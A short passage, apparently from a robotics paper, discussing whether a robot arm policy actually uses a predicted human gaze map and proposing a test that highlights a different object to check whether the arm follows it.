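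The predicted map shows where a person would look, but the policy may not use it, or may use it in unexpected ways. For example, it might treat the brightest spot as the target and use little else from the image. One could test this by giving the policy a map that highlights a different object and checking whether the arm moves towards that object.
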